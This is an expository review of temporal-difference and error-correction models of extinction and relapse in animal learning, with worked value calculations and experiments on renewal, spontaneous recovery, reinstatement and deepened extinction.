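# Temporal-difference and latent-cause models of extinction and relapse

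## Extinction, relapse and what a model has to explain

Extinction is both the procedure of withholding an outcome that a learner has come to expect and the decline in responding that follows. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less once the food stops. This decline often reverses, and the rat may start pressing again days later or in a different chamber, even though no food has arrived in the meantime. Relapse is any return of an extinguished response. Relapse matters in the clinic because exposure therapy, a common treatment for anxiety disorders, relies on extinction, and patients' fears often come back afterwards.

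Theories in which the learner keeps a single number for the value of a cue or an action have trouble explaining relapse. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method for training artificial agents that also serves as a model of animal learning, keeps such a number in its plain form. When the reward stops, the learner lowers this estimate until nothing of it remains. In latent-cause models, the learner instead infers that it has entered a new situation, learns a new value there and keeps the old one. This difference also matters for artificial agents that learn from reward. An agent that has only set aside the value of a means to a reward may return to that means after the payoff ends, which it would have no reason to do if it had unlearned the value.

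### A tone with a shock, a lever with food

In Pavlovian conditioning, the learner passively comes to expect an outcome, whereas in instrumental conditioning the learner acts to obtain it (Braun, 2020, *Lecture 9*). Extinction and relapse occur in both.

Charles, Moriarty and colleagues, in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, trained 32 rats in a chamber with its own smell, lighting and floor, Context A. In one session, they played a 20-second tone five times, each time ending with a two-second shock to the feet. Frightened rats freeze, so the experimenters measured fear by the share of time the rats spent motionless, which rose over the five pairings. Extinction began one day later for half the rats and 27 days later for the other half. It took place in a different chamber, Context B, in four daily sessions of 15 tones without shock, and freezing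 to the tone fell. On the same days, the rats also spent time in A with neither tone nor shock, which kept the two chambers equally familiar. The experimenters then played the tone five times in each chamber, still without shock. On the first test tone, 30 of the 32 rats froze more in A than in B, and the difference lasted for three tones. The delay between training and extinction had no detectable effect on this return of fear.

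Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) showed the instrumental counterpart in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*. Thirty-two hungry rats learned to press a lever in Context A, where the first press after a varying interval, 30 seconds on average, earned a food pellet. After five half-hour sessions, the rats had four more without food, half of them in Context B and half in A. Every rat was then tested with the lever for ten minutes in each chamber, again without food. The rats that had extinction in B pressed more than ten times as much in A as in B. Those that had stayed in A pressed 67.2% more in B, where pressing had never earned food. All 32 rats pressed more outside the chamber where extinction took place than inside it.

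Neither test included the outcome, so the rats could not have relearned the response during testing. Whatever drove the response had survived extinction in some form.

### The forms of relapse

Both experiments show renewal, which is relapse caused by leaving the extinction context. Three letters name the contexts of training, extinction and test, in that order. In ABA renewal, the test takes place in the training context, as in the tone experiment above. In ABC renewal, it takes place in a third context. When Charles and colleagues repeated their experiment and tested the rats in a familiar chamber where they had never received a shock, 29 of 32 froze more there on the first tone than in the extinction chamber. In AAB renewal, training and extinction share a context and the test takes place in another, as with the lever-pressing rats that moved to B. ABC and AAB renewal are especially important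 because a return to the training context cannot explain them.

The earliest reports of ABA and ABC renewal cited in Bouton's (2002) review, *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, are experiments he published with Robert Bolles in 1979. Later work found that long extinction does not prevent renewal. In one study Bouton describes, rats had eight training trials and then 84 extinction trials. Their fear was gone after about 20 extinction trials, but it came back when they returned to the training context. AAB renewal is the weakest of the three forms and the hardest to detect.

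Spontaneous recovery is relapse caused by the passage of time after extinction. Pavlov discovered it, and so in *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927) he described extinction as a change that "temporarily" turns a positive stimulus into an inhibitory one. Reports differ on how much responding returns. In Bouton's laboratory, responding on the first test trial could match the level at the end of training, though it usually dropped by the second trial. Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Extinction*, judge that recovery across the literature is rarely complete. Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, concluded from rats' freezing to a tone that the memory of extinction persists even after the fear has recovered.

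Reinstatement is relapse caused by presenting the outcome alone after extinction. An experimenter extinguishes a rat's fear of a tone, gives the rat a few shocks without the tone, and finds a day later that the tone frightens it again. In Bouton's experiments, this happened only when the rat received the shocks in the same context as the later test.

Reacquisition is relearning after extinction, when the cue or action and the outcome occur together again. It can be much faster than the original learning. Rabbits whose learned blink to a signal had been extinguished relearned it faster than rabbits new to the signal learned it. But Bouton also reports cases in fear conditioning and taste aversion where relearning was slower than the original learning, especially after many extinction trials. In some of these cases, there was separate evidence that the original learning was intact. A model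 therefore has to explain both fast and slow relearning.

Instrumental behaviour also shows a form of relapse called resurgence, the return of an extinguished action when a more recently rewarded alternative starts to produce less reward (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026, *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*).

### Prediction error and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

Most models of this kind of learning start from the prediction error, the difference between the outcome or value that the learner receives and the one it expected. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that each trial changes the value of a cue by a fraction of this error. With a single cue, the rule is

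V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the value of the cue, r is the outcome (1 for a shock, 0 for none), and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The original equation, which Navarro sets out in *RW1972*, has one factor for the cue and another for the outcome; α here stands for their product. Take α = 0.5 and a tone that starts with no value. Two trials with shock and one without give:

| Trial | Outcome r | Expected V | Prediction error | New V |
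|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The second shock changes the value less than the first because the learner half expected it. On the third trial the missing shock produces a negative error, and the value falls by half.

When several cues occur together, the learner adds their values to form one expectation, and the value of each cue present changes by α times the shared error. If a tone worth 0.6 and a light worth 0.4 come before a shock worth 1, the error is zero and neither cue's value changes. A cue can also have a negative value, which makes it a conditioned inhibitor, a signal that the outcome will not come.

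If the tone is the only cue, the rule treats extinction as unlearning. Ten trials without shock reduce a value of 0.75 to less than 0.001, almost the same as that of a tone that never predicted shock. Dunsmoor and colleagues consider the failure to predict recovery one of the model's more notable faults. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, object that the fault lies in leaving the context out of the list of cues, since a learner that cannot perceive the chamber can hardly respond differently in another one.

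### How a means acquires value

Pressing a lever has instrumental value to a rat, meaning that the rat values it only for what it brings. The same rule can describe how this value builds up, with V now standing for the value of pressing and r for the food. Each rewarded press moves V towards the value of the pellet.

A reward often comes more than one step after an action. Suppose a press turns on a light and food follows the light. After two pairings with food, at α = 0.5, the light has a value of 0.75. If the learner treats the light as an outcome worth 0.75, a press that turns it on produces an error of 0.75 − 0, and the value of pressing rises to 0.375. Value passes back from the food to the light, and from the light to the press. Temporal-difference learning generalizes this step, so an agent can learn to value the first move in a long chain even when only the last move is rewarded.

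A value acquired in this way is a cached value, a stored estimate of future reward that the learner uses without working out where the reward would come from. Animals do not always rely on cached values. To test whether they do, psychologists devalue the reward by making the food unattractive after training, then watch whether the animal still works for it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes an experiment by Steinfeld and Bouton in which rats had a little lever training in Context A and much more in Context B. After the food was devalued in both contexts, the rats' pressing in B was still a habit, insensitive to the food's current worth, while the same rats' pressing in A depended on it.

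### A value that has gone or a value out of use

The Rescorla-Wagner rule specifies how values change but takes as given the things they are assigned to. A learner also has to classify its current situation, and this classification is called its state. Bouton compares an extinguished cue to an ambiguous word such as "Fire!", which means one thing when shouted in a cinema and another in a shooting gallery. A listener who stays calm in the gallery still knows what the shout would mean in a cinema.

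Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, argue from an experiment with seven pigeons that animals learn what counts as the context, so the experimenter does not determine it by changing the wallpaper. A learner may treat two chambers as one situation, or treat a single chamber as two situations, one when food came and one when it did not.

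Bayes' rule describes how such a judgement should change with evidence. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation, called its posterior, is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a rat has learned that shock follows the tone on 90% of trials. It is 80% confident that this situation still holds and gives 20% to a new one in which shock never follows the tone. The tone then sounds without a shock. This outcome had a 10% chance under the old situation and was certain under the new one, so the weights are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dividing by their sum gives the new situation a posterior of 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. A second tone without a shock raises it to 96%.

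The rat's overall expectation of shock has dropped from 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9) to 0.26 after one tone without shock and 0.03 after two, and its fear should drop accordingly. But the 0.9 for the old situation has not changed in this example, so anything that persuades the rat that it is back in that situation will bring back the fear. If shock had followed the tone only half the time in training, one tone without shock would have raised the rat's probability for the new situation from 20% to only 33%. This fits the long-standing finding that extinction is slower after unreliable reward or punishment.

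An observer who saw only the response decline could not tell this rat from one that had unlearned the tone's value. Dunsmoor and colleagues list several beliefs that would produce the same loss of fear: the tone no longer predicts shock, it predicts shock less reliably than before, or it predicts shock as well as ever but something else is preventing the shock for now. These beliefs lead to different behavior only later, when the animal hears the tone in another place, after a delay, or after a shock without the tone.

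Such a test is more informative when the response returns, because a return shows that some of the old learning survived. If the response does not return, the value may be gone, or the test may not have brought the old situation to mind. A partial return could be explained either way. Dunsmoor and colleagues knew of no positive sign that a memory had been erased, so a weak recovery might equally reflect a stronger memory of extinction.

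## Temporal-difference learning: extinction as unlearning

A rat comes to value a light that precedes food, although no food is present when the light comes on. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007) point out in *PVLV* that the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain this if the learner applies it moment by moment, because the rule compares each expectation only with the reward present at that moment. In TD learning, the learner predicts all future reward and uses the value of the next state as evidence about that reward.

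### The update rule

When the learner moves from one state to the next, it changes the value of the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the learner leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and r is any reward it receives on the way. A reward's value is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed, so at γ = 1 it loses nothing. The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α is again the learning rate. If a state worth 0.5 leads, without reward, to a state worth 0.9, then with γ = 1 and α = 0.1 the error is 0.4 and the first state's value rises to 0.54. If the episode ends after s, there is no next state, and the update reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner rule for a single cue.

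A learner that has to choose what to do needs values for actions as well. Q(s, a) stands for the value of taking action a in state s, and its update has the same form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is the action the learner takes next. In Q-learning, a widely used variant, the target uses the best action available in s′, whether or not the learner goes on to take it. For a rat at a lever, pressing has one value and grooming another, and the rat mostly does whichever is worth more.

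Extinction requires no change to either formula. The reward r becomes 0, the error becomes negative, and the same rule that raised the cue's value now lowers it. With α = 0.1, a cue with a value of 1 that is now followed by nothing falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, with each drop smaller than the last. Much of the account's appeal is that it needs no separate mechanism for extinction, which would require its own justification.

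### The dip in dopamine

The best biological evidence for the rule comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. They fire a burst when an unexpected reward arrives. After training, they fire at the cue instead and no longer react to the reward. If the reward then fails to come, their firing drops below its usual level. LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* calls this drop a "dip" or "pause". The TD error follows the same pattern. An unannounced cue raises the expected reward from about 0 to 1, which is a positive error. A fully expected reward gives an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and a missing one gives 0 − 1 = −1.

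The match is quantitative in at least one case. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a review of the recordings, describes a task in which monkeys completed a sequence of steps, with reward more likely towards the end. The expected sum of future rewards was therefore highest in the middle of the sequence, and the dopamine responses closely followed the TD errors calculated from that sum.

Dopamine firing could match prediction error without playing any role in learning. To test this, Chang, Esber and colleagues (2015), in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors*, briefly silenced dopamine neurons with light, and the pause had the same effect as a natural negative error. In fear learning the signs are reversed, because a missing shock is better than the animal expected. Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons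 drive fear extinction learning*, found that dopamine neurons signal the missing shock and that this signal drives the loss of fear.

These findings are strong evidence for the prediction error but weaker evidence for unlearning. The dip shows that the animal received less reward than it expected, but not which stored value it then changed. A learner would have the same shortfall on the first unrewarded trial whether it then lowered the tone's old value or started a second value for a new situation.

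### A two-step chain

The TD rule has a less obvious consequence when a reward is several steps away. In a simple chain, state S leads to state K, and K leads to a reward of 1. S might be the sight of a lever and K the light that comes on after a press. After long training with γ = 1, both states have a value of 1. The reward then stops, but the learner keeps passing through S and K with α = 0.1, updating S before K on each pass.

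K leads to nothing, so it loses a tenth of its value on every pass. After n passes

K = 0.9ⁿ

S never meets the missing reward directly. Its target is the current value of K, so each pass leaves it with nine tenths of its own value plus one tenth of K's. Working this forward from S = 1 gives

S = 0.9ⁿ + n(0.1)(0.9ⁿ⁻¹)

| Unrewarded passes | Value of K | Value of S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
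| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

On the first pass, the value of S does not change, because K still has its full value when the learner arrives there. On the second pass, the error at S is only 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. S loses value slowly because it is updated toward the value of K, which is itself falling slowly. After n passes, the value of S divided by the value of K is 1 + n/9, so the ratio keeps growing for as long as extinction continues, even though both values approach zero. After 22 passes, the value of S is more than three times that of K. An extra state before S would still have a value of 0.62 at that point.

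If a learner values the steps towards a reward only because they lead to it, the early steps therefore stay attractive longest after the reward is lost, so the learner may set out readily and lose interest on the way.

The size of the effect depends on updating one step at a time. Many TD models add an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states that lets a single error change the values of all of them. Pan, Schmidt and colleagues (2005), in *Dopamine Cells Respond to Predicted Events during Classical Conditioning*, combined recordings of dopamine cells with TD modelling and argued that the brain's reward-learning network has such traces. If the trace of S still has 90% of its strength when the learner leaves K, the missing reward lowers the value of S directly, and after 22 passes S is worth 0.12 instead of 0.34. If the trace does not fade, the values of S and K decline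 together.

### Unlearning needs visits

Both formulas depend on the number of passes, not on elapsed time. The learner updates V(s) only when it leaves s, so a state it stops entering keeps its value from the last visit.

Suppose an experimenter places the learner directly in K for 22 unrewarded trials. The value of K falls to 0.10, but S keeps its value of 1 from the end of training because the learner has not been there. One pass through the chain then lowers S only to 0.91. The learner has the information to work out that S now leads to a nearly worthless state, but it uses the cached value of S without doing that calculation.

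A learner's own choices create the same problem without an experimenter. Suppose a fork before S offers a dependable alternative worth 0.2, and the learner always takes the more valuable branch. K falls below 0.2 after 16 unrewarded passes, but S takes 29. The learner then switches to the alternative and stops learning about S, whose value stays just under 0.2 indefinitely. If the alternative later drops to 0.1, the learner returns to S. Plain TD learning can therefore produce something like resurgence, because the learner switched before unlearning was complete.

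Exploration, in which a learner sometimes tries an option it does not prefer, removes the leftover value slowly. The value of S needs nine more passes to fall below 0.10, which would take about 180 choices if the learner tried the S branch once in every 20. Avoidance preserves fear in the same way, because an animal that stays away from a place where it was shocked cannot learn that the shocks have stopped.

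### What the plain model predicts about relapse

In a typical extinction experiment, the animal cannot avoid the cue. The experimenter plays the tone repeatedly, and the tone's value approaches zero. After that, plain TD learning's predictions depend on what counts as a state. In the simplest version, the tone is the same state wherever it sounds, so the learner keeps one value for it.

This rules out renewal. If 60 tones without shock reduce the tone's value to almost nothing in Context B, the learner uses that same value in Context A and in any third chamber. The model therefore predicts equally little freezing everywhere, but the rats tested by Charles and colleagues froze more in the training context. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007) concludes that extinction must include some process besides unlearning, because TD models that treat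 it only as unlearning cannot capture renewal. A model can avoid this problem by treating the chamber as one of the cues, but then it also learns about the chamber.

The model also cannot produce spontaneous recovery. An animal that spends a month in its home cage hears no tones, so the tone's value is not updated and remains what it was at the end of extinction. The model cannot produce reinstatement for a similar reason, since a shock without the tone does not change the tone's value.

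The speed of reacquisition depends on how far extinction has gone. If the cue's value has fallen to zero, relearning repeats the original learning and takes exactly as many trials. Any remaining value gives only a small head start. At α = 0.1, a cue whose value has fallen from 1 to 0.10 over 22 unrewarded trials is only one rewarded trial ahead of a new cue.

In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) compared the two speeds in mice. The mice heard two tones, each followed by sugar water on half its trials, and learned to lick in anticipation. In one group, the experimenters then presented the first tone without reward until the licking stopped, and afterwards did the same with both tones. When the sugar water returned, these mice licked to the first tone again within a few trials, much sooner than in original training.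 Dopamine release, measured in some of the mice, also came back quickly. If the tone's value had gone to zero, relearning should have taken as long as the original training.

A second group did relearn that slowly. These mice continued to get sugar water after the other tone while the first tone went unrewarded. They took as long to relearn the first tone as they had taken to learn it, and 40% never licked in response to it again. Jeong and colleagues interpret this as true erasure of the memory. The plain TD model accounts for only half of the result. It predicts slow relearning in both groups, because in each the first tone went unrewarded until the mice stopped responding to it.

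### A threshold for learning

A small change to the model makes relearning fast. In a variant by Randall O'Reilly and Yuko Munakata, a cue's stored value produces an expectation only when it exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, the animal expects nothing and does not respond. A missing reward then causes no error, so unlearning stops with part of the value still in place.

With a threshold of 0.45 and α = 0.1, a new cue's value rises by 0.1 on each rewarded trial while it is below the threshold, because the learner expects nothing and the full reward is a surprise. The value crosses the threshold on the fifth trial. After long training it is 1, and eight unrewarded trials bring it down to 0.43. The response disappears, and further unrewarded trials have no effect, however many there are. A single reward then raises the value to 0.53 and brings back the response, which took five rewarded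 trials to learn initially.

O'Reilly and colleagues put a related gate into PVLV, a model with one system for rewards and another for the cues that predict them. The cue system learns only when a reward is present or expected. They added the gate for a reason unrelated to relapse. Without it, the model would unlearn the cue every time it appeared, because the reward has not yet come. During extinction, the expectation of reward fades as rewards repeatedly fail to arrive. Once it drops below the gate's threshold, the cue system stops learning and keeps whatever value remains.

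This leftover value explains why long extinction need not erase anything, but it does not explain renewal, which occurs without a new reward. A value of 0.43 is below the threshold in every chamber, and only a new reward can raise it. The variant also fails to explain the cases Bouton reports in which relearning was slower than the original learning, because leftover value can only speed relearning.

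### What the dopamine recordings added

In *Tripartite mechanism of extinction suggested by dopamine neuron activity*, Pan, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) recorded dopamine neurons during extinction and built a TD model around the results. The burst of firing at the cue faded over unrewarded trials, as expected if extinction is unlearning. The cue also began to inhibit the neurons.

A cue whose value has only fallen to zero should leave the firing unchanged. With no punishments in the experiment, plain TD learning cannot push the cue's value from 1 to below 0. The inhibition doesn't quite rule out pure unlearning, though, because the error on entering a state depends on the value of the state before it. In the two-step chain after 22 passes, a learner moving from S to K goes from a value of 0.34 to 0.10, an error of −0.24. A waiting period that still had some value from training could therefore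 temporarily cause a dip at the cue, even in a learner that only unlearns.

Pan and colleagues took the inhibition as a sign of new learning. Song and Fellous, who later adapted the resulting model, describe it in *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards* (2014). The model combines two sets of weights, one positive and one negative, to give a cue's value. The learning rate was 0.005 for the positive weights and 0.2 for the negative ones, so a run of missing rewards can cancel a cue's value mostly by building up the negative weight, leaving much of the positive weight intact. When the reward returns, relearning is fast because the learner only has to remove the negative weight, which changes quickly.

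The model also includes forgetting, without which it would not produce spontaneous recovery. Suppose extinction ends with a positive weight of 0.8 and a negative weight of −0.8, so the cue's value is zero. If both weights halve during a month's rest, they still cancel out, but if only the negative weight halves, the cue's value rises to 0.4 and the response returns. Paskewitz and colleagues likewise found that their revision of the Rescorla-Wagner model produced spontaneous recovery when only the negative weights decayed, but not when all weights decayed equally.

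The model's success does not depend on the original learning rates. Song and Fellous raised the positive rate to 0.08, because at 0.005 the model needed hundreds of training trials, and cut the negative rate to 0.04. They also limited forgetting to the breaks between sessions. With these changes, the model still produced spontaneous recovery and fast relearning.

It did less well with unreliable rewards, for a reason that also applies to plain TD learning. A reward that comes half the time gives a cue a value of about 0.5, which at α = 0.1 falls below 0.10 after 16 unrewarded trials, compared with 22 for a cue worth 1. Responding should therefore extinguish sooner after unreliable reward, but after long training it extinguishes later. Song and Fellous tested the effect of shorter training by offering ten rats food pellets with tweezers. Each rat had 20 trials, with a pellet on 25%, 50%, 75%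 or 100% of them in different sessions. They then presented the tweezers empty until the rat had ignored them five times in a row. The rats persisted longer after 50% reward than after either 25% or 100%.

To reproduce this pattern, Song and Fellous added an arousal signal that speeds up learning and equals the reward probability when extinction begins. A rat that has always found food is more startled by empty tweezers and unlearns faster, which offsets the higher value it has to unlearn. The model then reproduces the pattern, but it needs a second set of weights, a forgetting process and a variable learning rate to fit extinction in a single chamber.

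Delamater and Westbrook (2013) argue in *Psychological and Neural Mechanisms of Experimental Extinction* that partial erasure combined with new inhibitory learning can account for all the main forms of relapse, including renewal. To produce renewal, the model of Pan and colleagues also needs some of the inhibition to belong to the place where extinction happened. If the positive and negative weights both belonged only to the tone, they would cancel out wherever it was played, and the response would not return in a new place.

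## Context as a safety signal: how error correction can protect the old value

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the prediction error on each trial updates the value of the chamber as well as the cues presented in it, so a place can acquire negative value just as a tone can. Paskewitz and colleagues use this to argue that error-correcting models erase the old value only if the modeller leaves out the context, which Rescorla and Wagner included in their 1972 paper.

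### How half the value survives

Suppose a tone has a value of 1 after training, and extinction takes place in Context B, which starts at 0. On the first tone without shock, the rat expects 1 + 0 = 1 and receives 0. The tone and Context B were both present, so at a learning rate of α = 0.1, each loses 0.1.

| Tones without shock | Value of tone | Value of B | Shock expected in B |
|---|---|---|---|
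| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.82 | −0.18 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.63 | −0.37 | 0.26 |
| 14 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

After 30 tones the rat expects no shock in B, so the missing shock causes no error and learning stops. B has become a conditioned inhibitor, or safety signal, and cancels the tone's remaining value. More tones in B would change nothing, which is consistent with the finding in Bouton's review that rats' fear returned after 84 extinction trials.

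In a third chamber with no value of its own, the tone produces an expectation of 0.5, which is ABC renewal. The training chamber may also keep a little value from the shocks. If training leaves the tone at 0.9 and Context A at 0.1, the same arithmetic gives an expectation of 0.55 for ABA renewal, 0.45 for ABC and 0.40 for AAB. AAB is the weakest, as in experiments, although the difference was small in the simulations by Paskewitz and colleagues.

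The model also explains reinstatement. Each shock the rat receives in B without the tone raises B's value, at first by 0.1. After four shocks, B's value is −0.1, and the tone produces an expectation of 0.4 there. Shocks in another chamber leave B's value at −0.5 and the rat unafraid in B, so the model also explains why reinstatement depends on where the shocks occur.

The tone keeps half its value only if it and the context have equal learning rates. In general, the tone keeps a share equal to the context's learning rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the context's value changes at a quarter of the tone's rate, the tone keeps 0.2 of its value. If it changes three times as fast, the tone keeps 0.75. A learner that takes little notice of its surroundings therefore unlearns more of the tone's value.

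### The floor at zero and the time between trials

Paskewitz and colleagues do not let the predicted outcome fall below zero, since a shock or a meal cannot come in a negative amount. The protection of the tone's value depends on this floor. Between tones, the rat sits in B and nothing happens. If B's value of −0.5 counted as a prediction of −0.5, each quiet interval would produce an error of +0.5, and B's value would climb back towards zero. The next tone would then produce another negative error and lose more of its own value. With five time steps of quiet before each tone and α = 0.1, the tone's value would fall below 0.01 after 60 trials. With the floor, the quiet intervals produce no error and the tone's value stays at about 0.5.

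An older experiment supports the floor. In 1974 Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla trained two inhibitors and then presented one of them repeatedly on its own. That inhibitor still reduced fear as much as the other. The original rule, without a floor, predicts that it would have lost this effect.

The intervals also explain why the tone's value can be near 1 and the context's near 0 when extinction starts. If the rat experienced only tones with shocks, the tone and the training chamber would share the value equally. But the rat also spends time in the chamber without shock, which lowers the chamber's value until most of the prediction comes from the tone.

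The same mechanism makes relearning in B slightly faster. At α = 0.1, the expected shock passes 0.5 on the seventh trial with a new tone in a new chamber. When the tone is relearned in B after extinction, it passes 0.5 on the fifth, because B's value rises from −0.5 on each trial and the intervals between trials don't lower it again. This saving is much smaller than in Jeong and colleagues' mice that relearned within a few trials.

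### The same arithmetic in temporal-difference learning

The calculation carries over to TD learning with linear features, in which the value of a state is the sum of the weights of the features present there:

V(s) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(s)

Here xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is not, and wᵢ is that feature's weight. The weight of each feature that is present changes by α times the TD error. At the last step of an episode, this update is the same as the one in the table above.

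Longer chains keep more of their value. Suppose both steps in the two-step chain from S to K are worth 1, and the reward stops in Context B. B is present at both steps, so it absorbs a share of the error twice on each pass. Learning stops when S and K have weights of 2/3 and B has −2/3. In a chain of n steps, each step keeps n/(n + 1) of its weight, so a nine-step chain keeps 90% of it while the learner predicts no reward at any step in B. However, a plain TD learner can predict values below zero, so if it also spends time in B away from the chain, B's weight drifts back up and the unlearning resumes.

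*SSCC TD* presents a TD model with features for contexts and cue combinations, and tests it on a classic renewal experiment. The animals had 40 pairings of a tone with food in one chamber and 28 tones without food in another. According to the paper, the context's own value undeniably contributes to renewal, especially when the test returns the animal to the training context, but it cannot explain every case.

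### Evidence for the safety signal

If the account is right, the extinction chamber should also reduce fear of other cues. Paskewitz and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Polack, Laborda and Miller that confirmed this in rats, and *Extinction produces context inhibition and multiple-context extinction reduces response recovery* (2013) reports context inhibition in people learning to predict outcomes. Experimenters do not always detect context inhibition, and to explain when they should, Paskewitz and colleagues add a rule that learning about a cue slows as the cue becomes familiar.

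A more direct test replaces the chamber with an inhibitor trained beforehand. If a tone with value 1 sounds together with a light with value −1, the rat expects no shock, so the tone should keep its value however often the shock fails to come. McConnell and Miller (2010), in *Protection from extinction provided by a conditioned inhibitor*, presented rats with a feared cue together with such an inhibitor during extinction. Afterwards, the cue still strongly suppressed the rats' ongoing behaviour, which was the measure of fear.

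The account also predicts, counterintuitively, that extra shocks delivered without the tone during extinction will make the later return of fear smaller. The shocks keep context B from becoming a safety signal, so the tone has to lose more value before the rat stops expecting a shock after it. Rauhut, Thomas and Ayres (2001) found this reduction in ABA renewal.

### Extinction in several places

Moving the rat to a new chamber removes the protection. After the rat's fear has gone in B, the tone still has a value of 0.5. Context C starts at 0, so the rat expects a shock of 0.5 there and is afraid again. Extinction in C splits the new error of −0.5 between the tone and C, leaving the tone at 0.25 and C at −0.25. Extinction in a third chamber, D, lowers the tone's value to 0.125. In a fourth chamber, the rat then expects a shock of 0.125, compared with 0.5 after any number of extinction trials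 in B alone.

Gunther, Denniston and Miller found in 1998 that rats were less afraid in a new chamber after extinction in three contexts than after extinction in one. The 2013 experiments on context inhibition showed the same benefit in people. Paskewitz and colleagues cite a trial in which exposure therapy for fear of spiders also worked better when it took place in several settings.

Despite these results, the old value may survive, because real chambers have features in common. Paskewitz and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the shared features would stay inhibitory and limit the benefit of changing contexts. Suppose every chamber has one shared feature, such as the sound of the same fan, and its value changes at the same rate as the values of the tone and the chamber's own features. After extinction in three chambers, the tone still has a value of 0.52 and the fan −0.48. On hearing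 the tone in a fourth chamber with the fan, a rat expects only 0.04, whereas a rat that had extinction in just one chamber would expect 0.33. But if the three-chamber rat hears the tone somewhere without the fan, it expects 0.52. Extinction in several places can make renewal rarer while leaving most of the tone's surviving value intact.

A different type of model also shows this benefit. *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* describes a neural network whose contexts each shared 80% of their input with the training context. For the same total amount of extinction, the network's fear output in a new context was lower after extinction in four contexts than in one. Chao and McConnell apply the competition between cue and context to training. If the shocks are spread across three places, no single place gains much value, so the cue should gain more than it would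 if all the shocks came in one place.

### Two extinguished cues at once

Another way to overcome the safety signal is to present together cues whose combined value is more than it can cancel. Suppose a rat has learned to fear a tone and a light, each with a value of 1, and the experimenter then extinguishes each cue separately in context B. Errors on both kinds of trial lower B's value, so learning stops with each cue at 0.67 and B at −0.67. If the experimenter then presents the tone and light together, B cancels only 0.67 of their combined value of 1.33, and the rat is afraid again. The new error lowers each cue to 0.44, whereas further trials with the tone alone would have left it at 0.67.

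Robert Rescorla named this effect deepened extinction in 2006, when he found that rats trained in this way showed less spontaneous recovery. *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake* also reports the intermediate step, in rats that pressed a lever for sucrose when a light, a noise or a clicker came on. Two days of extinction reduced their pressing. In a third session, the rats pressed more again when one signal appeared together with another, but pressed little when a signal appeared alone. A week later, responding recovered more to the signal that had been presented alone than to the one presented in combination. The error-correction arithmetic requires the brief return of responding, since without it there would be no error to drive further unlearning.

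Coelho, Dunsmoor and Phelps (2015) extended the finding to people and explained it by the same prediction error. They also list rat experiments in which deepened extinction reduced the recovery of cocaine seeking. This could matter for addiction, where typically fewer than half of people are still abstinent after three months, according to *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*. But an initial trial that combined feared stimuli in exposure therapy found no benefit.

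The effect also has a limit that the model does not predict. McConnell, Miguez and Miller (2013), in *Extinction with multiple excitors*, found less renewal in rats when a feared cue underwent extinction with a second feared cue than with neutral ones. Under the model, adding a third feared cue should reduce renewal further. If the cues are presented together and each starts extinction at a value of 1, the rule leaves each at 0.33 with two cues and at 0.25 with three. But the rats showed more renewal with three feared cues than with two.

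They replicated the result, then weakened the association between the two additional cues before extinction, and responding to the target cue decreased. This suggests that responding depended on what the cues had come to predict about each other, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule includes only what each cue predicts about the shock. Paskewitz and colleagues accept that their explanation fails to account for this finding and leave open whether a modified model could.

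### What the additions buy

In the simple model, a context has a single value, so it makes every extinguished cue equally safe there. In 2000, Harris and colleagues trained rats to fear two cues, then extinguished each cue in a different chamber. The rats were more afraid when each cue was tested in the other cue's chamber than when it was tested where it had been extinguished. The simple model predicts no difference, because both chambers should have been equally good safety signals.

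Paskewitz and colleagues therefore add configural features, such as "this tone in this chamber", which are present only when two particular cues occur together. If the values of the tone, the chamber and their combination change at equal rates, extinction leaves the tone at 0.67 and the other two at −0.33 each. The combination is absent in the second chamber, so the rat's expectation there is the tone's 0.67 plus that chamber's −0.33, or 0.33.

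With this addition, part of the original fear is attached to the combination of the tone and its training chamber, so the model predicts an immediate drop in fear when the tone sounds elsewhere. Rats in Pavlovian experiments generally show no such drop. Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that animals may start to notice combinations only during extinction, when the single cues have become misleading, but their model does not yet include this change.

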